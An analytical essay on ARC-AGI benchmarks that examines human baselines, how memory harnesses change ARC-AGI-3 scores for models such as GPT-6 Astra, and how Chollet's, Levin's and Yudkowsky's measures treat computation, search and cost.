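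Nobody has tested people on the five uses. For the new puzzles, the researchers checked only that at least one colleague other than the puzzle's author could draw the correct grid. People averaged 76% on the public training puzzles with three attempts. If they did that well on each of the five uses, and the results were unrelated, they would pass all five only about 25% of the time. A study of people might well find a higher figure, but without such a study, we can't conclude from the models' scores that their understanding is worse than ours.

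Sometimes the demonstrations also allow more than one reasonable rule. In one puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid contains a grey cell whose position determines the row's new colour. An existing program for generating extra examples extends this to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. When the researchers tested the models' programs on broader examples like these, only about 3% were right. They left these failures out of the main results because a solver had little reason to expect the broader rules. A rule that the puzzle's designer did not intend is not always a mistake, and these studies partly measure whether models guess what the designer had in mind.

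### One kind of puzzle and general intelligence

Even a model that always found the intended rule would have shown skill on only one kind of puzzle. Aguilera Briones points out that different measures of AGI can rate the same system differently. One proposal, by 33 researchers, compares AI with a well-educated adult across the abilities in a standard psychological model. By that measure, the systems of the time were strong in knowledge-heavy areas but critically weak at storing long-term memories. The grid puzzles do not test long-term memory, so they lack content validity as a measure of general intelligence.

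*Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* notes that renaming ARC as "ARC-AGI" gave the impression that solving it would amount to AGI. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* also makes a very strong claim for the tests, calling them "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence".

Defenders usually claim less than this. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet wrote that passing the test does not equate to achieving AGI and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. A forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, argues that a system must be able to solve ARC-AGI-2 to count as AGI, but that solving it isn't enough.

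Claiming only that general intelligence requires success on grid puzzles is a good answer to the complaint that success can't prove it, but even this claim is too strong. About a sixth of the people who tried the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles solved none of the ones they were given, and we would not conclude that they lack general intelligence. In the image experiments, the models often failed after stating the right rule. A failure is therefore good evidence against a system only if it could read the puzzle and write out the answer. The games raise similar concerns about memory and input.

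By the defenders' own logic, the near-perfect scores of recent models on the grid puzzles leave open how general their intelligence is.

### Which models the studies cover

| Study | Systems tested | People on the same variation |
|---|---|---|
| Moskvichev and colleagues, puzzles grouped by concept | Two 2020 competition programs, GPT-4 | 91%, three attempts |
| Beger and colleagues, stated rules | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | 73%, one attempt, images only |
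| Beger and colleagues, changed symbols | GPT-5.2 | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, added descriptions | GPT-4o, LLaVA-1.5 | Not tested |
| *PotARCin*, five uses | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 | Informal check of new puzzles |

None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Fable 5.2. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (October 2026) also uses controlled variations within families of puzzles, but only on small models. The older results may not apply to the newest models, because these score far higher on ARC-AGI-2 than GPT-5.2 did in the symbol experiment, even when GPT-5.2 was given the usual digits.

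The symbol test would be the easiest to repeat, since it only requires replacing ten characters. If Astra scored much lower but could still copy grids accurately in the new notation, familiarity with the format would explain part of its success. If its score hardly changed, Astra would not be relying on the digits, though it could still have practised on millions of similar puzzles.

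## How memory and input format change ARC-AGI-3 scores

Researchers can change not only the tasks in a test but also what a model remembers and sees while doing them. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, with the same weights and the same hidden games. We need to know what information each harness let Astra keep before treating either score as a measure of how well it learns.

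### The Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses

A model playing ARC-AGI-3 receives a new grid after every action, and a game can take hundreds of actions. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, every company's models play under the same conditions, writing notes as they play and deciding which ones to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the reasoning from earlier turns, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

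The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. ARC Prize tested Astra at six:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting changed the score by only about three points with the adapter, but by 45 in the Standard harness. Perhaps a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out much of the game again each turn, and more reasoning per turn helps it do so. But that doesn't explain why Astra scored twice as high with reasoning off as on low. Some of this could be chance, since ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* specifies one run per score rather than an average.

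In the bottom row, reasoning was off, so Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised its score by 61 points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with this setup than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Much of the adapter's benefit at this setting may therefore come from a better record of the game, but this is a guess, because ARC Prize gives no scores with only one of the adapter's features switched on.

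TNW also admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI had already found in July that memory was holding back GPT-5.6 Sol, the GPT-5.6 version it tested. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A 64-by-64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 grids. After 100 actions, it would no longer have been able to see more than half the game.

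OpenAI reran the games with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarized old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text, including its reasoning. It also reasoned less per move because it could build on what it had already worked out. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

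OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its explanation is convincing, and ARC Prize's later results for Astra support it. OpenAI published no separate scores for each setting, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

The 38.3% is also not comparable with official scores on the hidden games, though The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* sets it against Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's paper on the test describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but its testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6's official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper's description better.

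ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard method to keep comparisons between companies fair. Chollet, however, accepted the kind of settings OpenAI had used. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to all of a company's customers. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and costs. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from both harnesses.

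An ARC Prize test described by Noqta supports Chollet's distinction. A harness built around particular public games took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. Such a harness contains part of the solution, while keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about any particular game.

### Schema and rules written as programs

Schema, the harness built by Zeng and colleagues, does much more than preserve memory. The model has to write its understanding of the game as a program, P, that predicts what each action will do:

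(predicted next screen, new internal state) = P(internal state, current screen, action)

The internal state is information the program must store because the screen may not show it, such as which refuelling stations the player has used. Schema replays all recorded actions and reports every case where P predicted the wrong result, so that the model can correct P. The model can then use P to search for a sequence of moves that reaches a target, without using any actions in the real game. When the model plays the sequence, Schema checks each result and stops at the first wrong prediction.

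Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with coding harnesses from the models' own developers, in which a model can keep notes and run code:

| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

In the official harness, the same models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. These results are more reliable than the ones the team published in July, for which it kept the better of two scores on some games.

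Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time to see which mattered. They used Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the highest human action counts, where full Schema scored 72.9%. The score fell to 62.3% without the replay check, 59.2% without the search tools and 58.8% when the model described the rules in prose. It fell furthest, to 52.4%, when Schema no longer stopped at wrong predictions. In LS20, for example, that version treated refuelling stations as reusable. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

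The version of Schema without search tools shows how much an action count can depend on planning. By the start of LS20's fifth level, its program correctly predicted all 252 moves so far. But the model worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for full Schema. Because the scoring formula squares the ratio of actions, that difference would divide a level score by nearly 13, ignoring the upper limit. Slower learning of the rules may account for very little of the difference.

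All of Schema's ARC-AGI-3 scores are on the 25 public games, which anyone can study while designing a harness. Results on other games make it less likely that Schema only suits ARC. Astra played the 21 public games of DiG-bench, the test of undocumented facts, at medium, high and maximum effort. It won 19, 20 and 21 games with Schema, compared with 11, 16 and 19 in a basic harness.

Astra won 19 of 21 DiG-bench games with the basic harness. Those games are presented as short strings of text, unlike ARC's, so the result suggests that Astra had not simply prepared for ARC's format. The best earlier model had won 71.4% of DiG-bench's games. The games Astra played were public, so a run on hidden ones would be better evidence.

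A program can also serve as long-term memory. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms, Astra used Schema to work out that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, after the harness had condensed the conversation at least 20 times, Astra used the rule to plan a 38-move route through a new ice maze. Every move had the result the program predicted.

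### Is the problem seeing the grid?

In November 2026, Banwait argued in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that models fail at these games mainly because they misperceive the grid, rather than because they plan badly. Banwait had Gemini 3.1 Pro play the first level of LS20 with the grid in different formats. Given rows of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions without reaching the goal. Given a picture, it needed 12 to 24 actions. It needed 12 when a description of the layout was added, and six when it could also run code. The human baseline is about ten.

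This was a single trial on one easy level. In a second test, on a harder level, the model failed with screenshots alone but finished in six actions when Banwait added a briefing. Banwait takes this as evidence that the model could plan all along. But the briefing also explained the game's mechanics, so the model didn't have to learn the rules or interpret the picture on its own.

Banwait's own system, Sarbloh, uses ordinary code to find geometric facts, such as which places the player can reach and which shapes match when rotated. It presents these facts to the model as certain, and ideas about what objects are for as guesses, each with a one-action test. On 23 games that Banwait had not used in designing these methods, the code reconstructed every grid exactly. It identified the player's character in only 6 of 14 keyboard games, so a system that reads the grid perfectly still has a lot to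 learn by acting.

The full runs don't show how much improving perception helps. Sarbloh averaged 59.4% on the public games with its briefing and map switched off, and 63.5% with them on. The runs also differed in other ways, and Banwait does not treat the increase as a measured effect of perception. Sarbloh scored 16.53% on the competition's hidden games. Frieder's entry, built on the same Qwen model, scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, though Frieder had also altered and retrained the model.

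OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that perception is the main problem. GPT-5.6 received each screen as text in both harnesses, and its score nearly tripled when only its memory improved, so memory was clearly a large part of its problem. Schema's models also began with grids of colour numbers, but their programs had to identify objects before they could predict anything. A better description of the screen was therefore part of how they succeeded. Input format probably matters most for models that cannot make such a description themselves.

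### Late-2026 scores

More recent models still do better with more support, although some of them need it less:

| Model | Standard harness | Score in ARC Prize's results table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | – | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% or 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results table lists one score per model without naming the harness used. The scores for the two Astra models came from the Provider Adapter. Fable 5.2's probably did too, since its published scores on the Standard harness are much lower: Faisal gives 81.2%, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79%. Gemini 4 Argon's 97.46% is comparable to other models' Standard scores only if it also came from the Standard harness.

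GPT-6.2 Astra is about two points ahead of Fable 5.2 in the results table but roughly ten points behind in the Standard harness. The rankings differ because Fable 5.2 is better at playing from its own notes, while GPT-6.2 Astra does slightly better when it can use its developer's memory system.

### How much support a learner should get

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports ARC Prize's view that such a system should not need outside help with new tasks. This is a reasonable requirement for a system that is supposed to be general. Deciding what is worth writing down is a useful ability, and Fable 5.2's scores show that a model can do it fairly well.

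But the Standard harness is a poor match for how people took the test. A person who works out on the third move that a key rotates an object still remembers it on the fourth, without choosing to save it. Erasing most of people's thoughts after every move would be a bad way to measure how quickly they learn. ARC Prize's testing policy aims to give people and machines the same procedure, and the adapter seems closer to that aim in how it handles memory.

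Schema, by contrast, gives a model too much help for a fair comparison with people, who had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. ARC Prize makes the same point about PRO-LONG, the harness in which Astra wrote its own game-playing tools, and says such results reflect the model and its tools together. Even a general-purpose toolkit can raise a score enormously. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Opus 5, which had scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's official test. The higher score almost certainly comes from the public games, because outsiders can't run a commercial model on the hidden ones.

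### Efficiency of a model or of a system

A model's weights do not change while it plays a game, so whatever it learns about the game has to be in its notes, preserved reasoning or files. The learner whose efficiency Chollet's formula measures therefore has to be the model and its harness together.

Under the formula, general-purpose memory hardly increases the learner's priors, because it contains almost no information about how to win a particular game. It does reduce the experience the learner needs, because a system that forgets has to gather the same information again. A harness built around one game, however, would add a lot to the priors. Chollet made a similar distinction in his reply to OpenAI.

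A fixed harness is still useful for comparing models, but the scores depend on the harness as well as the weights. Changing the memory raised Astra's score by 37 points without giving it any new knowledge, so the lower score is not good evidence that it lacked either the relevant skills or a general learning mechanism.

On the accumulated-skill view, a missing skill could explain part of the gap. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so playing from notes alone may be unfamiliar to them. A developer could test this by training a copy of Astra on other tasks where it keeps only its notes between turns. If the copy then scored close to 99% in the Standard harness, most of the gap would have come from lack of practice at taking notes.

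## Counting computation and search

Letting Astra keep its reasoning also made the test cheaper. According to ARC Prize, the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, while the best run in the Standard harness cost $26,098. Chollet's formula ignores these costs. It lowers a learner's score for the information it starts with and the information it receives, but not for the amount of computation it does with that information.

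### Why Chollet left computation out

Chollet considered information the most useful thing to count for advancing AI research. He also listed other factors that a definition could include as penalties in its formula: the computation a finished skill program uses, the computation a learner needs to produce that program, time, energy and risk. He added that using information efficiently often goes along with saving energy and avoiding danger. For example, an animal that learns where the predators are from one encounter uses less energy and takes fewer risks than one that needs ten.

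The argument works less well for a computer, which can spend hours on the same three demonstrations without danger. By December 2024, OpenAI could raise o3's score by paying for more computation per puzzle. ARC Prize responded by requiring every reported result to include its cost, and its leaderboard now plots scores against cost. Kaggle competition entries on the leaderboard had a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents per puzzle.

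### How knowledge replaces search

Suppose the solution to a puzzle is a program 40 bits long. A learner knows nothing about the program, but can check any candidate against the demonstrations. There are 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about 1.1 trillion. Each bit of relevant knowledge rules out half of them:

| Bits known in advance | Candidates left | Longest search at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
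| 10 | 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 20 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 30 | 1,000 | A thousandth of a second |

A learner can therefore make up for missing knowledge with more search, and for slow search with more knowledge. But the knowledge has to be right, because a learner that wrongly rules out the half of the search space containing the solution can't find it by searching the other half.

Chollet's formula can't distinguish the first learner in this table from the third. If the demonstrations are enough to identify the program, the first learner gets all 40 bits from them, while the third starts with 20 bits and gets the other 20 from the demonstrations. Priors and experience add up to 40 bits for both, although the first learner may do a million times as much computation. If the program is also the shortest one that fits the demonstrations, the generalization difficulty is zero and both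 learners score zero.

### Levin's universal search

In the early 1970s the computer scientist Leonid Levin, excited by Kolmogorov's work on the length of programs, noticed that a similar construction gives one algorithm for every search problem. This algorithm is as fast as the best possible one, up to a constant factor.

Levin's method runs all possible programs side by side. Each program gets a share of the computing time, and the share halves with every extra bit of length, so a program of *l* bits gets 1/2ˡ of the total. If that program needs *t* steps to find an answer and check it, the whole search takes about:

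total steps = 2ˡ × t

Levin search requires answers that are easy to check, as they are when a program can try a candidate rule on a puzzle's demonstrations. The factor 2ˡ does not grow with the size of the problem. If a 40-bit program can solve mazes of any size, Levin search is about a trillion times slower than that program on both small and enormous mazes. Theorists call this optimal, but the slowdown makes it impractical.

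Taking the logarithm of the total gives Levin's measure of complexity. For a string of symbols, it is the lowest value of this sum among all the programs that produce the string:

Levin complexity = length in bits + log₂(running time in steps)

Suppose one program is 20 bits long and takes a trillion steps to print a string, while another is 30 bits long and takes a thousand. By Kolmogorov's measure, the first program is simpler because it is shorter. Levin's measure gives the first about 60 and the second about 40, so the second is simpler. Levin's measure is also computable, while Kolmogorov's is not, because a tester looking for the shortest program can never be sure that one still running won't eventually stop and print the string. Under Levin's measure, once the tester has a program with a total of 40, any other program still running after 2⁴⁰ steps can be ruled out.

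Levin search is relevant to the two views of quick learning because it is about as compact and general as a mechanism can be, yet it is slow. It takes only a few lines to describe and contains no knowledge of any subject. It speeds up when the programming language already contains useful routines. If the language has a 5-bit instruction for a routine that would otherwise take 25 bits to write, every program that uses the routine once becomes 20 bits shorter, and the search finds it about a million times sooner.

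A later extension of Levin search collects such pieces by reusing code that worked on earlier tasks. After practising on simpler tasks, it learned a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. On the accumulated-skill view, learning gets faster in much the same way. A defender of the compact-capacity view could reply that the brain may have a far better search method than Levin's, one suited to the regularities of the real world. That is possible, but the defender would have to explain the speed of such a compact mechanism as well as its generality.

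### Dividing results by resources

Yudkowsky suggested a different way to include computation in 2008. He first needed a measure of what a system achieves, which he described in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Count all the possible outcomes, then count those that are at least as good as the one the system brought about:

optimization in bits = log₂(all outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

There are a billion ways to fill a three-by-three grid with ten colours. If only one is correct, a system that produces it has achieved about 30 bits of optimization. If the colour of one cell doesn't matter, ten grids are correct, and a system that produces any of them has achieved about 27 bits.

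Yudkowsky then proposed dividing this number by the resources the system used. A senior AI researcher had suggested measuring a machine's intelligence by its memory, processing power and input bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought these resources should count against a machine's intelligence, not toward it, and quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that programmers should regard lines of code as spent, not produced. By this standard, Yudkowsky called evolution stupid compared with people.

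Others had already included resources in their definitions of intelligence. Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who defined intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Doug Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined it as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense search space.

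Yudkowsky's ratio penalizes extra computation much more than Levin's sum does. If two systems solve the same puzzle and one uses a thousand times as many steps, Yudkowsky's ratio gives it a thousandth of the other's score, while Levin's measure adds only about ten bits to its total. Neither measure is obviously right, but the choice matters a lot when systems differ this much in the computation they use. Yudkowsky's ratio also needs a single unit for resources, and there is no natural way to convert between seconds, joules, dollars and examples.

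### Search in the early ARC scores

The program that won the 2020 competition computed many pieces from the input grids and stacked them in layers to build the output, and *MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) attributes much of its success to this method. Solvers of this general type usually apply no more than three or four operations in a row. Choosing four operations in order from a library of 100 takes about 27 bits, but writing the same program without the library would take far more. The programmer supplied most of the solution by writing the library, and the search supplied the rest.

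Ferré's own solver, MADIL, searches much less. It looks for ways to break up the grids that shorten their description, and follows a few promising paths a long way instead of trying many short ones. It finds fairly complex rules in under a minute on one ordinary processor, but it scored only 7% in the 2024 competition, compared with 20.6% for the 2020 winner.

In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Ryan Greenblatt (2024) used a language model to guide the search. He had GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle. He then took the 12 most promising, gave the model their outputs, and had it write about 3,000 corrected versions. He chose the answer by a vote among the programs that reproduced all the demonstrations. The system solved 50% of a sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-1.

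Greenblatt found that each doubling in the number of programs added about three percentage points to the score. He estimated that reaching 50% without the correction step would have taken 100,000 programs per puzzle, and 1.5 million with his weakest prompt. The better prompt therefore reduced the search by about 3.9 bits and the correction step by about 3.6, where each bit halves the number of programs needed. These estimates assume that the trend continues well beyond the numbers of programs he tested.

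Ferré compares this kind of mass sampling to brute force. The method is similar, but the search is tiny for programs of this size. Eight thousand attempts can supply about 13 bits of a solution, while specifying a random 100-character Python program would take more than 600. The real requirement is lower because many programs would solve the same puzzle, but it is surely far above 13 bits. Nearly all the information had to come from what GPT-4o had learned in training and what it picked up from the demonstrations. Greenblatt similarly says that sampling 6,000 random Python programs would not work. He concludes that language models learn something from the examples in their input, contrary to what Chollet was saying at the time.

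### What o3 did with its computation

ARC Prize tested o3 on the 100 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 at two levels of computation:

| | Fewer attempts | More attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Text generated per puzzle, in tokens | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Pfister and Jud argue in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that o3 succeeded on ARC-AGI-1 by mass trial instead of intelligence. They point out that a small set of basic operations is enough to build every rule in the benchmark, and that a solver can test any combination on the demonstrations before it answers. A system with enough computing power can therefore keep trying combinations until one works. They see o3's bill of what they put at $3,460 per puzzle as a sign that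 it did this.

They add that most real problems don't allow such trials. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver who tries the wrong manoeuvre may crash. They think a robot can rehearse in a simulation only if its designers already know the conditions it will meet.

Their description of the puzzles is fair, but the table is a problem for their account of o3. o3 scored 75.7% with only six attempts, and multiplying the computation by about 170 added 12 points, or about 1.6 for each doubling. Each attempt ran to about 56,000 tokens, so o3 could have considered and rejected many ideas within a single attempt. Chollet guessed that it was searching through possible chains of reasoning, guided by the language model's knowledge. He denied that this was only brute force, since no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to the same score. OpenAI had also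 trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, which would have reduced the search it needed.

Money is a poor measure of computation. Pfister and Jud's $3,460 and ARC Prize's $4,560 are both costs for the same o3 run. ARC Prize recalculated the cost after OpenAI's prices changed, but the token count was the same.

### Why the cost fell

A year after o3's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for $11.64 per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues calculate that this was about 390 times cheaper than o3, but warn that most of the saving probably came from fewer parallel attempts. The cost was only half that of o3's six-attempt run, though the score was 15 points higher.

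Their warning is useful, but a model that scores higher with fewer attempts has also improved. A typical attempt is more likely to be right, so the model needs less search during the test. Part of the search may have moved into training. A developer who trains a model on millions of attempts at similar puzzles does that search once, and every later user benefits. On the accumulated-skill view, this is what getting better at learning usually involves. A better general method of reasoning would also reduce the number of attempts, so the drop is consistent with both views.

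Vahdati and colleagues estimate that a person's time costs 30 to 60 cents per puzzle at ordinary wages, and say that AI systems cost 10 to 100 times as much for comparable results. Their survey includes one exception, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 84.7% on ARC-AGI-1 for 17 cents per puzzle.

Their energy comparison has the same problem. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so two minutes of thought takes 2,400 joules, and they put AI's consumption at six or seven orders of magnitude more. That might be true of o3's most expensive run. But the 17 cents charged for Gemini 3 Flash would buy about 3 million joules at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is less than 1,300 times what the brain uses. The model cannot have used more than that unless Google charged less than the electricity cost.

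### What Astra and the human testers cost

Astra's run with the Provider Adapter covered 55 hidden games at an average of about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers at least $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed. If people completed 42% of the hidden games, as they did with the public ones, each completed game would cost about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost per game. The gap would be smaller if people completed fewer of them.

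More reasoning did not always cost more. In the Standard harness, Astra cost $49,791 with reasoning switched off and $26,098 at maximum effort, and the more expensive run scored 27 points lower. One likely reason is that every move costs money, and a model that misunderstands a game keeps making moves until the test stops it. More reasoning before each move can lower the total cost by reducing the number of moves.

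ARC Prize also prices the energy a tester's brain uses. At 20 watts, a 90-minute session uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours, worth 0.6 cents, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. On that basis, Astra costs about 500,000 times as much as a person. The comparison is lopsided because it sets the model's full retail price, which also has to cover chips, buildings and staff, against only the electricity cost of a brain.

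It also leaves out how each player learned to play. At 20 watts, a 25-year-old's brain has used about 4,400 kilowatt-hours since birth, worth nearly $900 at the same price. That energy supported everything the person learned, and Astra's training serves all its users, so it's unclear how much of either to attribute to one game.

### Moves that the score leaves out

In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues equated action efficiency with learning efficiency. But the scoring in *ARC-AGI-3* doesn't count moves a model tries in simulation.

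If a level takes 20 moves and the player has five keys, there are about 95 trillion possible key sequences. With Schema, the harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, the model can search the possible positions in simulation and then make only the 20 winning moves. It gets the same score as a player who saw the answer at once. *ARC-AGI-3* states that action efficiency penalizes brute force, but this is true only of trial and error in the game itself, not in a simulation of it.

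Counting only moves in the real game makes sense partly because testers can apply the same rule to people, whose imagined moves nobody can count. Real moves also correspond to the mistakes that Pfister and Jud worry about, such as spoiled coffee and crashed cars. A system that makes its mistakes in simulation avoids that damage. Schema also weakens Pfister and Jud's claim that simulation requires conditions known in advance, because models using it discover the rules by playing. Still, a low action count shows only that a system needed little contact with the game, not that it used little computation.

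### How the ranking changes

This table compares a person, a leading model and CompressARC, the tiny network that trains on one puzzle at a time. The leading model is Gemini 3 Flash for the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and Astra for the games. CompressARC's cost and energy are estimates based on a graphics card drawing 300 watts for 20 minutes.

| Resource counted | Person | Leading model | Small solver | Ranking, least used first |
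|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples per puzzle | About 3 | About 3 | About 3 | Tie |
| Actions per game level | Human baseline | 52% fewer on average | Cannot play | Model, person |
| Money per puzzle | 30 to 60 cents in wages | 17 cents | About 2 cents of electricity | Small solver, model, person |
| Energy per puzzle | About 2,400 joules | Probably under 3 million joules | About 360,000 joules | Person first, the others uncertain |
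| Pretraining data | Years of experience, little of it with puzzles | Trillions of words | None | Small solver, person, model |

Each of the three comes first by at least one count. CompressARC's two wins are less impressive because it solves only about 20% of the puzzles, while people averaged 60% with two attempts and Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.7%. Chollet recommended comparing efficiency only between systems that reach the same level of skill, and spending more money on CompressARC in its present form would not get it to 60%.

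The tie on examples also hides a difference, because the formula would count what the model learned about similar puzzles in training.

The resource to count depends partly on what the system is for. A hospital that sees a rare disease twice a year needs a system that learns from few cases, and would hardly care about a bill of $342. A company that wants to sort a billion photographs needs a low cost per picture, and can probably supply as many examples as the system needs.
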